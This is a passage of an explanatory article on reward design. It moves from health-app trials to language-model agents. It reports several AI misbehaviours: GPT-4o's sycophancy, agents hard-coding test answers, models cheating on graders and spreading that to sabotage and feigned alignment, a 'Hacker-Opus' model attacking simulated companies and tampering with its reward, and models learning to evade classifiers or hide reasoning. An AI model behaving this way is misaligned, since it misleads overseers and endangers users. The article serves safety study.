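| Yellow | The algorithm's ability to learn or personalise | App data failed to arrive because growing enrolment pushed requests over a limit |
| Green | Later analysis, if nobody records the fault | Some participants received blank schedules |

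Red and yellow faults triggered an immediate email to the engineers. The blank schedules, however, were found by clinical staff, when a dashboard showed that few participants had any prompts on their phones. The algorithm was working properly, but another program had stopped waiting for its output and sent empty schedules. Trella and colleagues class this fault as green, although a participant with a blank schedule presumably got no prompts at all. Automatic checks on the algorithm alone would probably have missed it.

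### What the algorithm learned

The trial enrolled 79 people, but an engineering fault spoiled the data for seven of them. Trella and colleagues used the other 72 to test whether the algorithm had learned when prompts work. For each of 16 situations, such as a morning after a week of poor brushing, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no advantage in that situation, and checked whether the algorithm's estimates from the real trial stood out from the simulated ones.

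The algorithm learned that an evening prompt was worth sending to someone who had brushed their teeth poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned that a morning prompt was not worth sending to someone who brushed almost well enough, had received more prompts and had opened the app. Morning prompts for poor brushers also seemed increasingly worthwhile as the trial went on, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance.

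These estimates are of the reward, which includes the designers' penalty for prompts, so they don't measure how much better people brushed. Trella and colleagues left the main analysis of the health effects to separate work.

The reward also couldn't correct for a prompt that came at the wrong time. Participants stated their usual brushing times at the start of the trial, and *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) notes that the prompt times then stayed fixed. If someone brushed earlier than they had said, the prompt would arrive too late, and the algorithm might estimate that prompts don't work on that person. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) used brushing times from 68 of the participants to test a way of scheduling prompts that accounts for uncertainty about when people brush.

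### Opening an app instead of eating less salt

LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure, aims to get participants to eat less salt, but it has no sensor for salt intake, whereas Oralytics could measure brushing. Its app can send a notification when a participant's phone shows that they have arrived at a restaurant or grocery shop. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) explain in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* that laboratory tests can't measure a single meal choice quickly enough, and that asking participants each time would be a burden and might give unreliable answers. They therefore give the algorithm a reward of 1 if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise. The app can suggest low-salt food, so opening it is a plausible sign that the participant is thinking about salt.

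A participant who opens the app and then orders a salty meal still earns the algorithm a reward of 1, while one who chooses a low-salt meal from memory, without opening the app, earns it 0. This reward could lead the algorithm to send notifications in the wrong places. Suppose a notification in a restaurant makes people 30 percentage points more likely to open the app but only 5 points more likely to choose low-salt food, while one in a shop raises app opens by 10 points and low-salt choices by 15. Measured by reward, notifications would appear three times as effective in restaurants, although they increase low-salt choices three times as much in shops.

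Gonzalez and colleagues expect opening the app to become a worse proxy for progress as the treatment succeeds. In the first few months, most participants are not yet used to looking for low-salt food, so opening the app is a reasonable sign of progress. By the last month, someone who has learned what to buy may no longer need the app. Notifications would then appear to have little effect, and the algorithm would send fewer, even if they were still useful as reminders. The team accepted this because too many notifications would annoy people anyway.

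Unlike the Oralytics reward, this one deducts nothing for sending a notification. Sending a notification therefore raises the expected reward if it makes someone even slightly more likely to open the app, however annoying it is. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest adding a penalty in future work.

The team monitored both software failures and the algorithm's decisions. They caught a data collection problem after a software update and fixed it within days. They also grouped decisions by the intended probability of a notification, in steps of 5 percentage points, and compared that probability with how often notifications actually went out. The difference was statistically significant in three groups, which the team considered acceptable. With at most 20 groups and 95% confidence intervals, chance alone would produce about one significant difference. This check can confirm that the software carries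 out the policy, but a policy that got people to open the app without reducing their salt intake would also pass.

The trial's design tests the proxy better. After two months, half of the participants who receive notifications switch to the learned policy, and the other half keep the original one, which sends a notification on 80% of visits. If the first group opened the app more often but ate no less salt than the second, the reward would have trained the algorithm toward the wrong goal.

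## Reward signals and guard rails for language-model agents

LowSalt4Life 2 counts a notification as a success when someone opens the app. ChatGPT has a similarly easy signal, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down people use to rate an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI added this feedback to the reward for an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's language models. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

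OpenAI describes its own training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training then makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Each signal has a weight, like the features of a driving reward.

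OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Adding the signals' scores together can produce this pattern. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.3 points higher than the frank one.

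| Signals in the reward | Weight of the primary signal | Lead of the frank answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 100% | 0.30 |
| One new signal with a weight of 30% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Both new signals with a weight of 30% each | 40% | −0.06 |

An engineer who tried the new signals one at a time would see the frank answer score higher each time, but training favours flattery when the reward includes both signals.

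OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, and the model did well on the behaviour tests. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used ChatGPT. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will do well on such a trial, because the trial relies on the same kind of feedback as the reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

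OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. Its explanation was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so the case doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

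### Graders for agents

A language-model agent works through a task by calling tools, for example to edit files, run programs or use a website. For such work, developers often replace human ratings with a grader, which may be a program that runs tests or another language model that scores the result.

A grader rewards whatever passes its check. Suppose an agent has to write a program that plans the hospital cart's routes, and the grader tries the program on five pairs of rooms. A program that finds the shortest path will earn a reward of 1, but so will one that just lists the five expected answers, which is useless for any other trip. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the research institute MIRI, reports that agents often cheat by hard-coding solutions to tests. It also reports that these hacks have come to involve more steps and more complex ones.

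A broken test makes things worse, because the task can then only teach the model to cheat. Suppose one of the five expected answers is wrong because the hospital has closed a corridor, so no honest program can pass all five tests. GRPO, the training method that compares answers within a group, might sample four programs. If all four are honest, they score 0 and the model learns nothing. If one contains the list of expected answers, it scores 1. The group's average is then 0.25 and its standard deviation 0.43, so training raises the cheating program's probability, with a standardised score of 1.73, and lowers the probability of each honest program, with a score of −0.58.

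### Safety gridworlds as text

Researchers usually discover such hacks in finished commercial models, which they cannot retrain to find the cause. To study them in a setting they could control, Çağatan and Zhao converted nine small grid tasks into text. They trained small models on these tasks and also tested four larger models that had not been trained on them: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before acting. The prompts contained the map and the available actions but did not explain the goal, the rewards or the safety rule.

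The table gives the average observed (proxy) and hidden (true) rewards for two of the models.

| Task | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen3 with reasoning | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Tomato Watering | Qwen3 with reasoning | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
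| Boat Race | Qwen3 with reasoning | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | GPT-5-mini | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3 with reasoning | −1.6 | 41.3 |

Some good scores were accidental. In the Safe Interruptibility environment, an agent should not avoid a tile that may shut it down. The reasoning version of Qwen3 scored 41.3 because it misidentified the tile as an object to collect and walked into it. From the score alone, an engineer would have concluded that the model accepted being shut down.

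A low hidden reward might also mean only that the model hadn't been told the goal. To check this, Çağatan and Zhao told the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 that the goal in Boat Race was to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, so the missing instruction explained much of the failure. But the reasoning version had scored 48 without that instruction.

The small models earned an observed reward of about 22 by stepping on and off one arrow tile, while the reasoning model earned 24, mostly by completing laps. Racing therefore earned at least as much proxy reward as cheating. The small models settled on the cheat because they found it first and never sampled a full lap.

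Çağatan and Zhao tried to correct this with four changes to training:

- They gave credit for individual steps instead of whole runs.
- They added a prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move.
- They let the model see its last ten steps instead of its last two.
- They rewarded randomness in the model's choice of words. A small bonus made no difference to the cheating, and one ten times larger made the model incoherent.

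None of the four changes worked. With the exploration prompt, the model explored more at first, but it adopted the unsafe shortcut in Absent Supervisor as soon as it found it. This is unsurprising for that task, because the shortcut yields more observed reward when the supervisor is away, and none of the changes altered the reward. Training also included a weak penalty throughout for diverging from the original model, but this did not prevent the cheating either.

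Gridworlds bear little resemblance to office work, so *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) rewrites some of them as realistic jobs. Absent Supervisor becomes a compliance review while the auditor is away, and Boat Race becomes a support desk where an agent can close tickets to improve its resolution figures without helping anyone. The reward structure stays the same, so researchers can test whether a fault in the grid version also appears in the job version.

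### When cheating spreads

A model that hard-codes test answers does limited harm if it behaves well everywhere else. Several teams have trained models to cheat to test whether they still behave well in other situations.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) collected over a thousand examples of cheating on short, harmless tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. They then fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4.1, to imitate these examples. The models also misbehaved on kinds of task that were not in the examples.

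*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* measures one form of this spread. After fine-tuning on cheats that did minor harm, the rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The increase was greater for GPT-4.1 than for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were artificial and similarly structured, so part of the rise may come from the models recognising the format. The starting rate of 28% is also notable because the experimenters had not trained those models to cheat.

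In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model learns to cheat because cheating is rewarded, rather than by imitating written examples. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in extra training documents or in its prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had used in real training. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers intended, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt to sabotage code. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

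One remedy was to change the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour. This may be because cheating against instructions teaches a model to ignore what people want more generally, whereas cheating with permission does not.

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a related study of this method, called inoculation prompting, in four settings where models learned from flawed examples. In one setting, the examples showed code that passed the tests by cheating, and the researchers added a sentence to every training prompt asking for code that cheated in this way. When they later used ordinary prompts, the model wrote correct solutions. The method is useful when developers know that their data contain cheating but removing it all is impractical, though they must know what kind of cheating to ask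 for.

Models differ in how readily they take up cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned two smaller open models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, both found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. The Qwen model had also been slow to learn cheating through reinforcement learning. A test that asks a model to cheat therefore measures whether it can find exploits, but not whether it is inclined to use them.

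### A model that cheated only for a grader

In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 tasks that the company knew were exploitable. The tasks came from real training, where monitoring had caught a model cheating on them or a quality review had found a flaw. The researchers named the resulting model Hacker-Opus and consider it a plausible stand-in for a model whose developers had made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

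Hacker-Opus was tested in simulated cybersecurity exercises, in which another language model generated the response to each tool call, so no real system was at risk. Some scenarios drew on real events, including a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Hacker-Opus attacked simulated outside companies to get the answers to its exercise, even after describing them as real. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward and gave dangerous advice about weapons to satisfy a grader.

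The same model before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several of the company's publicly available models misbehaved less in the same simulations. These models had also had extensive reinforcement learning, so more training alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Anthropic concludes that its investment in finding and repairing faulty tasks is a major reason its released models behave better. The evidence supports this, but it comes from the company assessing its own work, and a training run consisting only of exploitable tasks is an extreme case.

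Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or pursued reward beyond the task at hand. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a commentary on the experiment, says that the model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it in a prompt that its answer would be graded and showing it the grader.

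OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model can hack a reward without doing this. The highway car that waited on the ramp had a policy that happened to score well, but no representation of a grader. A reward-seeking model can apply the same aim to any new task with a grader, which would explain why Hacker-Opus's misbehaviour spread from one graded task to another. The wider misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues saw fits this pattern less well. They used a different starting model and different tasks, and nobody seems to know yet which difference matters.

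The finding means that an average across test scenarios can hide dangerous behaviour. Suppose 95 of 100 scenarios have no visible grader, and a model misbehaves half the time in the other five but never in the 95. Its average rate of misbehaviour is 2.5%, which might look acceptable, but the model is dangerous in half of the situations where it can gain from misbehaving. Qi and colleagues say that Hacker-Opus's misalignment is very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. Testers would need to report results separately for scenarios with and without a visible grader.

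### Repairing tasks and rewards

Developers spent much of 2026 trying to keep such tasks out of training. In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

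By spring the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged over 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as exploitable rewards, broken instructions and wrong settings, and returned them to training only after they were repaired and passed the new review. The process still missed some faults, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

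After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It has also added tasks that train good conduct directly. Anthropic's September 2026 alignment assessment of its cybersecurity incidents reports that adding more of these tasks reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. The test used situations outside the training set. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, so the improvement doesn't show that faulty tasks had caused it.

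Designers can also grade the agent's method as well as its result. A second grader could read the route-planning program and reject it if it contains a list of expected answers. But the new grader is also a proxy. The reward for honesty was meant to encourage a model to admit problems, but Mythos Preview learned to add caveats instead. A designer could reward a caveat only if it describes a real fault and penalize it otherwise, but someone would then have to know which faults are real.

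An agent's written reasoning is more useful to developers for finding faulty tasks than as part of the reward. It can reveal reward hacking, and MIRI cites a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification in the model's reasoning. But a model that loses reward for what it writes there may learn to hide its real reasons, so Anthropic tries not to train on this reasoning. It discovered that it had done so by accident in some training runs, which was one of the reasons for the April overhaul, when it added technical safeguards against a repeat.

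### Paying an agent to stop

Anthropic found that exploitable tasks and tasks that no one can solve without cheating contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. Reviewing tasks will not catch all of these, so designers can also reward an agent for stopping and reporting that a task is broken.

The size of this reward needs some care. If every report earned 1, the agent would report every task and solve none. Suppose instead that a correct report earns 1 and a mistaken one earns 0, and that honest work succeeds on 40% of sound tasks and never on broken ones. For an agent that puts the probability of a broken task at $p$, the average rewards are

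$$\text{report}=p,\qquad \text{honest work}=0.4\,(1-p)$$

Reporting earns more when $p$ is above 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. The better of the two honest choices is worth at least 0.29 whatever $p$ is.

If a cheat always passes unless the grader detects it, its expected reward is 1 minus the grader's detection rate. With the reward for reporting, honesty earns more than cheating on every task if the grader detects more than 71% of cheats. Without that reward, honest work on a task that is certainly broken earns nothing, so cheating earns more unless the grader detects every cheat or deducts reward for cheating.

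The detection rate has to rise as the tasks get harder. If honest work succeeds on only 10% of sound tasks, the better honest choice can be worth as little as 0.1/1.1, or 9%, so the grader must catch more than 91% of cheats. The scheme also requires developers to know which reports are correct. To find out, they could mix in tasks they have broken on purpose, as long as the agent can't tell these from tasks broken by accident.

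Designers could also make honesty a constraint and let training set its weight, as Constrained GRPO does for driving rules. The constraint would still cover only the cheating that the grader recognises.

### Guard rails that stop the agent

Rewards affect an agent only through training, so developers also check its actions as it runs. After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic built a classifier for its cybersecurity evaluations to detect attempts to leave the test environment. If the classifier flags an action, it stops the action from taking effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

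The company put a similar classifier into its riskier training tasks, but modified it so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading the classifier. A policy that trains behind a guard rail may learn to avoid being overridden, as the cart did with its button. An agent that loses its reward whenever the classifier ends a task can get more reward either by behaving well or by making bad behaviour look harmless. This matters less in an evaluation, because the model isn't learning from the result.

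Ending the task is sensible in a test environment but isn't always safe elsewhere. If a language model is driving a car towards a queue of traffic and refuses to act, the car keeps moving. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore propose guard rails that predict where an action will lead and replace risky actions with safer ones.

Their approach comes from control theory. Let $m(s)$ be a safety margin, a number that falls below zero when something has gone badly wrong. For a car it could be the distance to the nearest vehicle less a minimum gap, and for a shopping agent the balance of its account. One way to score an action $a$ in state $s$, if it leads to state $s'$, is

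$$Q(s,a)=\min\Big(m(s'),\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big)$$

This is the lowest margin that will occur from then on if the agent acts as safely as possible. Because it is a minimum, a profitable week can't make up for a bankruptcy, as it could in an ordinary return, which adds up rewards.

Suppose a shopping agent has $100 and its task is to buy a printer for $80. An unwanted subscription will renew overnight for $120 unless the agent cancels it first, and the agent has time for only one action.

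| Action today | Balance after the action | Lowest balance to come |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the printer | $20 | −$100 |
| Do nothing | $100 | −$20 |
| Cancel the subscription | $100 | $100 |

A classifier given only the proposed action would classify it as an ordinary purchase within the balance. A guard rail that blocks the purchase and stops the agent would still leave the account overdrawn. The predictive guard rail replaces the purchase with the cancellation, so the agent can buy the printer the next day and have $20 left.

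This resembles the shield that worked backwards from the closed door, but nobody can list every state of a shop or a road, so Pandya and colleagues train the guard rail by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of actions. The guard rail uses an AI model's internal representation of the situation, and developers can put the same one around different agents. In simulated driving and online shopping, it steered language-model agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while they continued to perform their tasks.

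A learned guard rail cannot offer the guarantee that a shield with a correct model does, because its estimates can be wrong, as some were in the tests by Oh and colleagues. A guard rail that learns from outcomes also needs experience of bad outcomes. For collisions and bankruptcies, that experience has to come from a simulator that resembles the real road or shop.

A guard rail also needs a measure of harm. A crash or an overdrawn account is easy to record, but the harm from GPT-4o's flattery was not. A guard rail trained to predict and prevent thumbs-downs would probably have let the flattering answers through, because the users in the trial liked them.
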